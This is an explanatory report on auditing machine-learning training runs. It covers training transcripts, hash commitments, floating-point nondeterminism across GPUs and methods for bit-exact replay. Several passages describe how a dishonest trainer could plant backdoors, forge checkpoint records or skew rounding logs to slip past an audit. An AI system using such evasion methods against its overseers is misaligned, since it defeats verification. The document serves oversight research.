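# Auditing an AI training run after the fact: what a trainer and an independent auditor must share

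## What is an audit of a training run, and who has to trust whom?

An audit of a training run is an independent check of which data, what procedure and how much computation a trainer used to produce a machine-learning model. The trainer is the company, laboratory or service that trained the model. Testing the model, by contrast, examines only the finished product. The auditor works from records the trainer kept during the run. In the most direct kind of audit, the auditor repeats some or all of the training from those records and looks for differences from the original run.

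Companies and governments both have reasons to want such audits. Many companies lack the machines to train a large model, so they pay a service to do it and receive the model's weights without seeing how they were produced. Governments may want to enforce rules on the largest training runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for this that borrows from the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

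### A run of 1,000 steps

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. For example, a trainer might train a small model with one million weights on 32,000 examples, going through them once in 1,000 steps. Each step uses 32 examples, called a batch.

In one training step the computer runs the batch through the model and measures the error of the outputs (the forward pass). It then works backwards to find, for every weight, how a small change would raise or lower that error (the backward pass). The result is the gradient. Finally it moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Most update rules smooth this last move with running averages of recent gradients, and these averages are the optimizer state. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, accordingly count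 four parts to a step: forward pass, backward pass, weight update and optimizer-state update. If w stands for the weights, o for the optimizer state, B for the batch and r for any random choices, step t is

(wₜ, oₜ) = f(wₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, Bₜ, rₜ)

and the run is this function applied 1,000 times. Replay, which means running part or all of the training again, relies on f giving the same output whenever it gets the same input. Where a replay gives exactly the same bits as the original, the run has bitwise reproducibility.

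To repeat a training step, an auditor needs the optimizer state, which is easy to overlook, as well as the weights. Suppose the update rule keeps a running average made of nine-tenths of the old average and one-tenth of the new gradient, and moves each weight in proportion to it. If one weight's average is 0.5 after step 500 and its gradient in step 501 is 0.1, the new average is 0.46. An auditor who has the weights from step 500 but not the average, and starts it at zero, gets 0.01 and moves that weight one forty-sixth as far as the trainer did. A checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume exactly, therefore holds both the weights and the optimizer state. Arun and colleagues note that under Adam, a very common update rule, the optimizer state is twice the size of the weights. In the small run, at four bytes a number, the weights take up 4 megabytes and a whole checkpoint takes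 up 12 megabytes. A trainer who saves one at the start and another after every 100 steps ends with eleven checkpoints, 132 megabytes in all, and ten segments between them.

Training also involves chance, because the starting weights are random and trainers usually shuffle the examples. Computers produce the random numbers for both with a generator whose output depends entirely on one starting number, the random seed, so anyone with the seed and the same generator can reproduce them. The seed often also fixes the data order, the exact sequence in which examples went into batches. The training transcript is the full record that an auditor needs (code, settings, seeds, data order, checkpoints).

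In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) resumed a real run from such materials. They started from a checkpoint of the language model OLMo 2 1B that the Allen Institute for AI had released with its optimizer state. They rebuilt the seeded data order for the next 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of training and reran that stage, replacing about 0.2% of the original material with 7,814 documents they chose.

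A trainer can also bind itself to a transcript without showing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code. Changing one bit of the file gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. Publishing a checkpoint's hash therefore commits the trainer to that file, which it can keep secret but cannot later swap for another. A Merkle tree does this for many files at once. The trainer hashes the eleven checkpoints, hashes those codes together in pairs, and continues until one code remains, the root. To show later that a file is the checkpoint from step 500, the trainer hands over the file and at most four other hashes from the tree, and anyone can recompute the root.

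The trainer must commit to its files before the segments to be checked are chosen. If it knew the selection in advance, it could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer publishes a root after every epoch (one pass through the data), and only then are the segments drawn, using randomness that did not exist before. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for paid training services, follows the same order. A commitment shows only that a file has not changed since it was committed, not that its contents are genuine.

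### The parties and their fears

A client or a regulator wants the audit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) imagine an education start-up that pays a trainer to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its own teaching material. The trainer might slip in examples that spread misinformation, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only particular prompts trigger. It might also stop training early to save money, a shortcut that Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) also list in *Hawkeye*. For the regulator, Shavit instead assumes a trainer that is a "covert adversary", which will break a rule only if it can still look compliant, and would perhaps spend more than the original run cost to forge a clean record.

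An honest trainer also has reason to worry about disclosure, because the transcript holds most of what makes its business valuable. Shavit expects trainers to refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Another worry is false rejection, in which an audit wrongly finds an honest trainer guilty of misconduct. This can happen because different chips round and add numbers differently, so a correct replay can fail to match the original, a divergence known as numerical drift. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. They tested models of no more than 500,000 weights, and the rate may not hold for large ones.

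The auditor worries that the trainer will falsify the record. Some forgeries are simple. A trainer could claim that weights from the middle of a forbidden run are random starting weights and that training had not yet begun. Or it could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last had stopped. To prevent this splitting, Shavit proposes requiring trainers to generate all starting weights from a known generator and a short seed, which an auditor can check. Several research groups have used more elaborate forgeries to fool Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme in which the trainer logs checkpoints and the auditor replays some of the training between them.

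When the trainer and the auditor disagree, a referee has to decide who is right, usually without the resources to train the model. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a referee able to run perhaps one epoch can penalize the trainer for bad training or the auditor for a false alarm. Arun and colleagues let the client act as referee, after a procedure that narrows the dispute to a single operation.

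These schemes still require trust. Srivastava and colleagues promise to catch any attack that changes the weights if at least one auditor is honest. Verde gives the same job to several trainers, at least one of whom must be honest; if they all cheat, the referee accepts a wrong result. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the protocol and leave collusion to later work. The client therefore trusts a checker instead of the trainer, which is an improvement mainly if the checker has no stake in the result. The trainer must also trust the checker with its secrets. It can decline, but refusing to cooperate counts against it in both Shavit's scheme and that of Srivastava and colleagues.

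### Three different claims

"The trainer did what it said" combines three claims: that it followed the stated procedure, used only the stated data, and used the stated amount of computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats the verification of training data, of computing workloads and of the training itself as separate unsolved problems, and the small run shows why. A trainer who performs all 1,000 steps by the stated rule but replaces 50 of the 32,000 examples with its own has lied only about the data. A trainer who stops at step 600 has done less computing than it stated, but may have used only permitted data. A trainer who completes all 1,000 steps correctly and then edits a few weights by hand has broken only the claim about procedure.

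The claim about data is harder to verify than it looks because it is a claim that something was absent from training. Reuel and colleagues point out that finding nothing objectionable in a dataset does not help much, since the developer may have trained on a different one. The auditor has to show that the weights were trained on that dataset and on nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the second requirement with a certificate meant to give confidence that a run contained no undeclared updates, so that a verifier can check for a given sample's absence from the training data as well as its presence.

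A client worries that the trainer used less computing than it claimed, while a regulator with a reporting threshold worries that it used more. Replaying all ten segments of the small run would show that 1,000 steps lead from the starting weights to the final ones, which should satisfy the client. It would not show that the trainer's machines did nothing else that month. Shavit concedes that published transcripts cannot rule out undisclosed models, so his proposal adds activity logs on the chips and a register of chip owners.

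### Why not just test the finished model?

Behavioural tests miss a backdoor if the testers don't think to try the input that triggers it. The weights also do not record how many steps produced them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a trainer who substitutes a weaker checkpoint and still passes an evaluation on a known test set; in the small run, the weights from step 900 might do just as well as those from step 1,000. In the paper's remedy, the trainer must commit to the model before the auditor picks the test questions. This is a sound way to certify what a model achieves, but by design it does not check how the model was trained.

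Data looks more promising, because models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training. Membership inference tries to exploit this to tell whether a particular document was in the training set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object that such a test is worth little without a known rate of false accusations. To know that rate one must know how the model would have behaved had it never seen the document, and for a large commercial model nobody outside can train that second model. (An auditor with the means to do so could replay the run instead.)

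The OLMo experiment supplies this missing comparison, but the results are still weak. Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one of each pair at random for training. The comparison model, which had not seen the chosen documents, came from the Allen Institute's own run, which was identical except for the substitutions. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, their main test caught 3.8% of new documents that the model had seen once, and a refined version caught 8.8%. The test did better with repetition, catching most papers once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times. Pooling also helped, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection. All these results come from one model with a billion parameters and one stage of training, and an outsider would have a poorer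 comparison model.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random marker strings that a data owner plants before publication, statistical watermarks in the text, and long passages extracted from the model. Each can show that a trainer used particular data, but none helps an auditor establish that the trainer used nothing else.

### Replay and its alternatives

Replay means rerunning some or all of the steps from the transcript and comparing the resulting weights with the trainer's. Statistical evidence means looking for traces that honest training leaves in the model or its logs. For example, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the correlation between a model's behaviour and the order of its training examples. Proofs and trusted hardware replace the auditor's own computation with a guarantee, which comes from either a zero-knowledge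 proof or attested hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof as a way to show that a model came from a specified training procedure. The proof reveals nothing else about the inputs. Attested hardware is a chip that signs a statement of what code it ran.

Replay is central among these methods for practical reasons. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself. Statistical checks take little computation, but when Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs by copying genuine training statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish them from honest runs, and only re-execution exposed them. Liu and Sharma combine methods, pairing a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step with occasional replay, on models of up to two billion parameters.

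However, replay is demanding for both the trainer and the auditor. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking a model's answers rather than its training, gets bit-for-bit identical results only by requiring everyone involved to use the same GPU model (GPUs are the chips on which most AI runs). Replaying a training run must meet further conditions.

| What replay assumes | Why it matters | What fails without it |
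| --- | --- | --- |
| The same hardware and software | The same arithmetic in the same order gives the same bits | Honest runs drift apart, so the auditor must either reject honest trainers or allow a margin in which a cheat can hide |
| The same data in the same order, with the same seeds | Every step depends on its batch and its random choices | The auditor trains a different and equally valid model, and a mismatch proves nothing |
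| Saved checkpoints, including optimizer state | The auditor can start at any segment and compare at its end | Only a rerun from the first step remains; with weights alone, a resumed run goes wrong at once |
| Comparable computing power | A full replay costs about as much as the original run | The auditor can check only a sample, and misconduct may sit in the segments it skips |
| An auditor trusted with secrets | Ordinary replay needs the data, code and weights in readable form | The trainer refuses, or the audit shrinks to whatever the trainer will disclose |

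## Why do two honest runs on different hardware produce different models?

Honest runs on different hardware begin to differ because of rounding. Computers round after almost every addition, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders, so their sums can differ slightly. Training carries these tiny differences forward from step to step.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

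Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds a fixed number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a decimal example with three-digit mantissas. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format can store only 1,250, so the last 3.4 is lost.

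FP16, a 16-bit format, has a 10-bit mantissa and a largest value of 65,504. Near that value, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart. Badash and colleagues take a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65503, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so it rounds to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Both answers are correct under the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which fixes the result of each addition but not the order of several. The number of possible answers grows quickly as sums get longer. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, made up of four numbers and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

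Multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in training, consists of long sums of products. Badash and colleagues give a case with four products: 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001. The exact total is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0. Grouping alone is enough to produce both answers. Suppose the chip keeps its running totals in a 32-bit format, in which numbers near 65504 are about 0.004 apart, so that adding 0.001 to 65504 changes nothing:

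(65504 + 0.001) + (−65504 + 0.001) = 0

(65504 − 65504) + (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.002

Adding from left to right would give 0.001, which neither chip returned. These groupings illustrate the effect, but the two chips may have used other groupings. Badash and colleagues also found that the matrix units in the two chips' generations share the same structure, so the software that divided up the sum may have caused the difference.

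### What sets the order

A GPU is fast because thousands of small cores work at once. The three NVIDIA models that Srivastava and colleagues compared, the Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti and A40, have 3,840, 4,352 and 10,752 cores respectively. Software divides the work to suit the chip. For example, a matrix product whose result has 1,024 rows and columns divides into 64 standard tiles of 128 by 128, which Thinking Machines Lab notes is too few to keep a GPU busy. The software can then split every sum in two, give the halves to different processors, and add the partial results at the end. A smaller chip may not need the split, in which case the software groups the same numbers differently.

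Memory timing matters when many processors add to one shared total. Programmers often use an atomic add, which guarantees that every contribution counts but lets them arrive in any order. The order depends on which processor gets its data first. Cache size, which differs between GPU models, affects this order. Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that clock speed and temperature also affect it, and these vary on a single chip. Srivastava and colleagues list memory delays among the causes of divergence between GPU types, but in their experiments repeated runs on one type matched exactly, so timing did not change the results there. The differences between types more likely came from how the work was divided and from the chips' arithmetic.

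NVIDIA only partly documents the arithmetic of its Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction, so researchers have had to work out the rules by experiment. According to measurements that Cankaya draws on, an A100 Tensor Core adds eight products and the running total together. It shifts all nine numbers to the scale of the largest, cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains. Other chip generations do this differently, and no software setting changes the order inside one instruction. Exponentials and square roots come from lookup tables in the chip, whose entries can be off by up to two units in the last digit. These details depend on the chip model and not the individual card, which helps auditors. A100s rented from two cloud companies gave Cankaya identical bits.

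Software can matter as much as the chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same matrix product. The library chooses a kernel based on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the library's version. Cankaya ran the same language model on A100s under different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical bits, while versions 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1–5% in the model's intermediate results, which an auditor could not have predicted from the version numbers.

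"The same software" also covers many packages. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to serving, and found that they depend on 11,508 packages. Most of these play no part in the arithmetic of training, but someone has to establish which ones do.

The choice of kernel also depends on how many examples the chip processes together. Most matrix kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that the result for one example can change with the size of the batch around it. The transcript fixes the batch for each training step, but each chip's share depends on the number of chips, so an auditor who spreads the same batch over fewer chips may trigger different kernels.

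### Sums across many chips

Large runs also sum gradients across chips. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the chips then add their gradients. They can add them in a ring, where a partial total passes from one chip to the next, or in a tree, where pairs of chips combine first. If four chips held the four products from the A100 example as their gradients for one weight, a ring would give 0.001, and a tree would give 0 or 0.002 depending on the pairs.

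Tensor parallelism splits single matrix products across chips and adds the partial results, so the number of chips can change the result. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip some of the model's layers, and the chips only pass results along. Cankaya ran one model on one, two and four A100s using pipeline parallelism, and the output did not change.

Developers choose these arrangements for speed and accuracy, which can complicate an audit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its language model of that name. For a large part of the model, the chips compress their gradients to 16 bits before exchanging them, which halves the traffic. Each chip then adds up its share in 32-bit arithmetic, because ring and tree methods would build up rounding errors at low precision. The compression uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down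 at random, so an exact replay would also have to repeat those random choices. (Random generators can themselves disagree between GPU models, even with the same seed.)

### Results that vary on repetition, and results that vary with the set-up

Engineers call two different things nondeterministic. In true nondeterminism, the same program gives different bits when rerun on the same machine with the same inputs, usually because of atomic adds. Cankaya uses the term non-invariance for a milder problem, in which the result repeats on a fixed set-up but changes with the GPU model, the library version or the batch size. A trainer can deal with non-invariance by recording the set-up. The trainer has to remove true nondeterminism from the code before the run starts, because recording it would require logging the order of the additions, which is impractical.

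Cankaya tested how much of each there is in ordinary inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs, by running two popular inference programs unmodified and without special deterministic settings. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs gave identical bits, except with some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Cankaya traced the differences to kernels that used atomic adds. For one such model, switching to another kernel restored exact repetition. Thinking Machines Lab had already argued in 2025 that a language model's forward pass typically contains no atomic adds, and that users see varying answers because the server's load, and with it the batch size, keeps changing.

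PyTorch, the standard training library, has a deterministic mode, but turning it on does not always make a run repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of memory-saving methods in language models, includes a reproducibility check on NVIDIA's GH200. A rerun within the same process matched the first run at only 30% of positions in the text, and deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one attention routine in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library. With that routine off, all positions matched, even across machines, and the model ran no slower. A trainer who uses deterministic mode would therefore do well to rerun a few steps and check that the results match bit for bit.

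For inference without atomic adds, Cankaya lists what a verifier must know to reproduce an output exactly:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format in use
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

Most of these stay fixed while a system runs, and the batch size adds only one number per pass, so the record takes almost no storage. Cankaya also found that the number format produced the largest differences, followed by the attention software and then the GPU model. An auditor who uses the same GPU model with a different attention library may therefore end up further from the original than one who uses the same library on a different GPU model.

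Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. They did not test the backward pass or the adding of gradients across chips, where atomic adds are more common. FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel, uses atomic adds in some versions of its backward pass, though it also has a deterministic option. Thinking Machines Lab names FlashAttention's backward pass as the one common operation in language models for which avoiding atomic adds requires a lot of extra computation, and mentions a variant that avoids them but uses 40% more arithmetic.

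The list must also be longer for training. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, adds the training code, the dataset, the settings, the GPU driver, the layout of the network between chips, and the random numbers that the run actually drew. In a distributed run, those numbers can depend on how the machines are scheduled as well as on the seed.

### How far the runs drift apart

Srivastava and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest measurements of drift in training. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, for 100 passes through 50,000 pictures, and adapted the 117-million-weight language model GPT-2 to Shakespeare's text. They ran each task on the three GPU types with the same software version, random seed and PyTorch deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same GPU type gave identical results, but the weights differed between types, and the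 gap kept growing as training went on.

The growth follows from the way training feeds each step's result into the next. Let dₜ be the gap between two runs after step t. Each step adds some fresh rounding difference e and may also stretch the gap that is already there by a factor of 1 + g:

dₜ ≈ (1 + g)dₜ₋₁ + e

In the small run of 1,000 steps, suppose the error in one step, e, is one ten-millionth. If steps never stretch the gap (g = 0), it ends at 0.0001. If each step stretches it by 1%, it ends at about 0.21, roughly 2,000 times larger. These numbers are invented, and in real training the stretching varies and can be negative. But because steps can stretch the gap, an auditor cannot work out the final drift by multiplying the error in one step by the number of steps.

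Srivastava and colleagues also compared the drift with the effect of shuffling the data differently, an equally legitimate change. Across ten pairs of models, the average distance between the final weights was 1.1 when only the GPU type differed and 133.2 when the data order differed, more than a hundred times as large. The distances between the models' outputs were 0.26 and 5.3, respectively. Models trained on different GPUs reached similar overall accuracy, though they could disagree on individual predictions.

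Even a small drift defeats an audit that compares hashes. In these experiments, no checkpoint would have matched after the runs diverged, so the auditor would have rejected an honest trainer. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers left distributed training, which adds another layer of sums, to future work.

### How common is deterministic training now?

Trained models can sometimes be reproduced bit for bit. Srivastava and colleagues repeated runs exactly on matching GPUs, and Hatta describes an earlier project that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. Hatta also cites PyTorch's guidance that training can repeat on a given platform and software release, but is not generally guaranteed to repeat on others. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they say that trained models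 cannot be reproduced bit for bit and conclude that a model's hash is no evidence of how it was made. They are right, though, about what an outsider can do with most released models.

Progress has been fastest in inference. Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant kernels in 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and *Detent* (2026) describe how developers of the two main open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have built on them. According to Cankaya, the original kernels reduce throughput by about 20%.

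This work also matters for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes answers and then learns from their scores. Trainers often generate the answers with one program and compute the updates with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to each word. *Detent* lists four projects that have made these probabilities match bit for bit. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no comparable fix that anyone had evaluated for text-to-image models.

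DeepSeek gives the most detailed account of deterministic kernels in a large developer's training system. Its engineers wanted the same bits across initial training, later training and inference, mainly to find bugs and trace sudden jumps in the error. They identified three sources of nondeterminism, chiefly in the backward pass. The first was in attention, where processors summed gradients with atomic adds. The engineers gave each processor its own buffer and then added the buffers in a fixed order. The second arose because DeepSeek-V4 sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts, and chips writing to the same buffer were assigned positions in it only as they wrote. The engineers fixed the token order in advance and separated the buffers. The third was a small matrix product that had to be split for speed, and the engineers now store its parts separately and add them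 in a fixed order.

DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout and stopped splitting sums in most matrix products to achieve batch invariance. It reports minimal overhead and, after further tuning, matrix products about as fast as before in most major cases. If other developers can match that, lost speed is no longer much of an argument against deterministic training. But these are DeepSeek's own figures, and having deterministic kernels doesn't prove that a training run can be replayed.

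Another check takes less compute but shows less. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which engineers regularly hash the copies of the model held on different groups of chips to confirm that they are still identical. The check caught several sources of nondeterminism in Muon, a newer update rule that involves more matrix products than Adam, and the engineers fixed them by forcing deterministic kernels. A clean result does not show that a second run would match the first. All the copies normally receive the same summed gradient, so they can agree with one another even when the order of that sum would change in a second run.

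### Faults and restarts

Hardware also fails, and large runs fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that hardware-related failures caused 78% of the interruptions in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. A run can last for months, and *SCOUT* (2026), which presents a system for locating such failures, says engineers usually replace, repair or exclude the faulty machine and restart from the latest complete and clean checkpoint.

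An auditor can still check a run that was restarted, but only if the transcript records the restart. If the trainer resumes with fewer chips, they sum the gradients in a different order from then on, and an auditor who assumes the original layout will get different bits. The trainer also repeats the steps taken since the checkpoint, so the logs may contain two versions of those steps, only one of which leads to the final model.

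Silent data corruption is harder to handle. A faulty chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, and training continues. To find such chips, engineers on the 32,000-GPU job run a deterministic version of training on single servers and compare the checkpoints. Healthy servers should produce bit-identical checkpoints, so a mismatch suggests a faulty server. To make the test repeatable, the engineers turn off the optimizations for flash attention (a faster way of computing attention), force cuDNN to use deterministic algorithms, and disable its automatic choice of the fastest kernel. They use these settings for a diagnostic test, so the test is not evidence that the main job repeats exactly.

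A silent fault can cause a mismatch even when the records are perfect and the equipment is identical. The auditor reruns the segment on healthy chips and gets the right numbers, while the honest trainer's checkpoint contains wrong ones. Repeating the segment on a third machine would confirm that the checkpoint is wrong, but it would not show whether a faulty chip or a person had changed it.

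## Can an auditor with different hardware still reproduce the same bits?

An auditor can reproduce training bit for bit on different hardware, but usually only if the trainer prepared for it before the run. Renting the same type of GPU that the trainer used is simpler, but it isn't always possible, because a regulator may own other machines and old chips disappear from the market. If only a few companies own the right hardware, the auditor is likely to be one of the trainer's competitors or suppliers.

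Researchers have developed several ways to reproduce the same bits on different hardware. The auditor can copy the trainer's rounding, both parties can add numbers in an agreed order, or the auditor can imitate the trainer's chip in software. A newer method makes the sums exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

Rounding differences start in the last digits of a number. If both parties compute with more digits than the model needs and then round the result, most of the differences disappear. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer computes each layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds it to 32 bits before passing it on. The trainer does the same with the gradients in the backward pass.

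This fails when the two parties' results fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which a computer adds 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, then rounds the total to 16 bits. Adding in that order gives 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before 13.1628132 gives 23.3828125. The nearest 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is exactly 23.3828125. The larger total therefore rounds up to 23.390625, while the smaller one is a tie, which the standard rule here rounds down to 23.375. Rounding has increased the difference between the totals from two millionths to 0.0156, making it about 8,000 times as large.

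To prevent this, the trainer keeps a rounding log with one entry ("up", "down" or "ignore") for every number it rounds. Suppose the trainer got 23.3828144 and the auditor got 23.3828125. The trainer rounds up to 23.390625 and logs "up". The auditor would have rounded down, but follows the log and rounds up to 23.390625 too, so both continue from the same value.

The "ignore" entry prevents the opposite mistake. If the trainer computes 23.375001 and the auditor computes 23.374999, both round to 23.375, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 23.359375 instead. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" unless a number is further than a set threshold from the value it rounds to.

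The method depends on a limit to how much two chips' results can differ in a single operation. Srivastava and colleagues found that a threshold just above a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was enough for the usual kinds of layer. This result is experimental, and Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees errors will stay within the extra digits.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on the ResNet-50 and GPT-2 runs described above, with every pairing of the three GPU types as trainer and auditor, and the final weights were identical every time. With rounding but no log, the weights still diverged. The researchers also had to change how the runs drew random numbers for dropout, which sets random outputs to zero during training. Given the same seed, PyTorch produced identical lists of random numbers on five GPU models only when the lists had at most 40,960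 numbers, so the researchers built longer lists from pieces of that size.

The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues do not say whether the ordinary run already used 64-bit arithmetic. If it did, these ratios do not include the slowdown from the extra precision, which would be large for a trainer who normally works in 16 bits.

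Storage is a bigger problem. Five log entries fit into one byte, because five three-way choices have 243 combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. After further compression, the log took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so a complete log would fill about 7.5 terabytes, for a model whose weights take less than 100 MB. Proof-of-Learning would require saving GPT-2's full state at every step for a comparable check, which takes 2.78 GB each time.

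The auditor needs hardly any of this log. The auditor corrected an average of about 25 numbers per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, fewer than one in a million of those logged. With coarser rounding, the auditor made no corrections, but training was slower. The trainer still has to log everything because nobody can yet reliably predict where two chips' results will differ.

A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. If it knew which chip the auditor would use, it could find the numbers near a boundary, try both directions, and keep the model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues answer that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, since every candidate would still come from the agreed data and settings. They add that the small number of corrections limits the trainer's options. This second argument is weaker, because 25 corrections per step add up to about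 two million over the ResNet-50 run. The stronger limits are that each choice changes the model very little and that testing a choice means training again from that point.

The published correction rule doesn't check whether the auditor's own number is near a boundary, so a trainer could log a false direction anywhere and the auditor would follow it. An auditor should add that check and treat an unusually large number of corrections as a warning.

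### Adding in a fixed order

RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, needs no log because the trainer and the auditor both run it, and it adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Arun and colleagues wrote it for Verde, their procedure for settling disputes, which works only if honest parties always get the same bits.

In a matrix product, every entry of the result is a separate sum:

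cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₖbₖⱼ

RepOps lets the chip compute many entries at the same time, in any order, but makes it add the products within each entry from first to last. With the four products from the A100 example, every chip would return 0.001. The exact sum is 0.002, but an audit needs the two parties to get the same result, even if it is slightly inaccurate.

A fixed order is not enough on its own. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe the other differences that the library now removes:

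- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere.
- Each manufacturer has its own random number generator. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list, so it doesn't matter how a chip divides up the work.

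RepOps is slower than ordinary software because it leaves part of the chip idle. For large matrix products, Arun and colleagues report an overhead of less than 30% over standard PyTorch in their introduction, but their benchmarks show about 35% on an NVIDIA T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. The benchmark figures are safer to use. Training a Llama language model with one billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4. Small models use small matrices, which leave more of the chip idle, and DistilBERT (66 million weights) took 312% longer to train on the A100.

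All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic, the format in which NVIDIA's chips most consistently follow the floating-point standard. Arun and colleagues present low-precision training as an advantage of RepOps over rounding logs, but the version they tested did not support low-precision training. A trainer who would otherwise use 16-bit arithmetic therefore loses its speed too. The 2025 version also worked with only one GPU each for the trainer and the auditor.

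### Replaying a cluster's work on one machine

Gensyn has since extended the method to many GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. The run had 80,957 steps and took almost 28 days. They designed the run so that an auditor could replay any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

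The 48 GPUs were in six servers of eight. In each step, the eight GPUs in each server summed the gradients from their shares of the batch, and then the six servers summed their results. NVIDIA's standard communication library sets the order of these sums to suit the network. When Donaghy and colleagues repeated the sums within a server on one device, the result agreed with the library's to about one part in 100 billion, but the bits differed.

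They therefore replaced the library's sums with their own. Within a server, the GPUs exchange their gradients without doing any arithmetic, and each GPU then adds the eight contributions to its part in a fixed order. The servers combine their results in pairs. If g₁ to g₆ are the six servers' gradients, the total is

((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

The auditor's machine works through the 48 shares one after another and adds them in the same pattern. To take an average, an ordinary processor divides by six, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one-sixth, so the answers can differ in the last digit. Open-1B's software avoids this by always multiplying.

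The slowdown was much larger than in the single-GPU tests. On one server, RepOps in 16-bit arithmetic ran 12 times slower than standard PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues reduced the slowdown by doing most of the matrix work in 8-bit integers. Whole numbers add up exactly in any order as long as the total fits in the space available, so the software can use the chip's fast matrix units. Training was then 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. The slowdown was smaller on six servers partly because the slow network between them slowed the standard version more.

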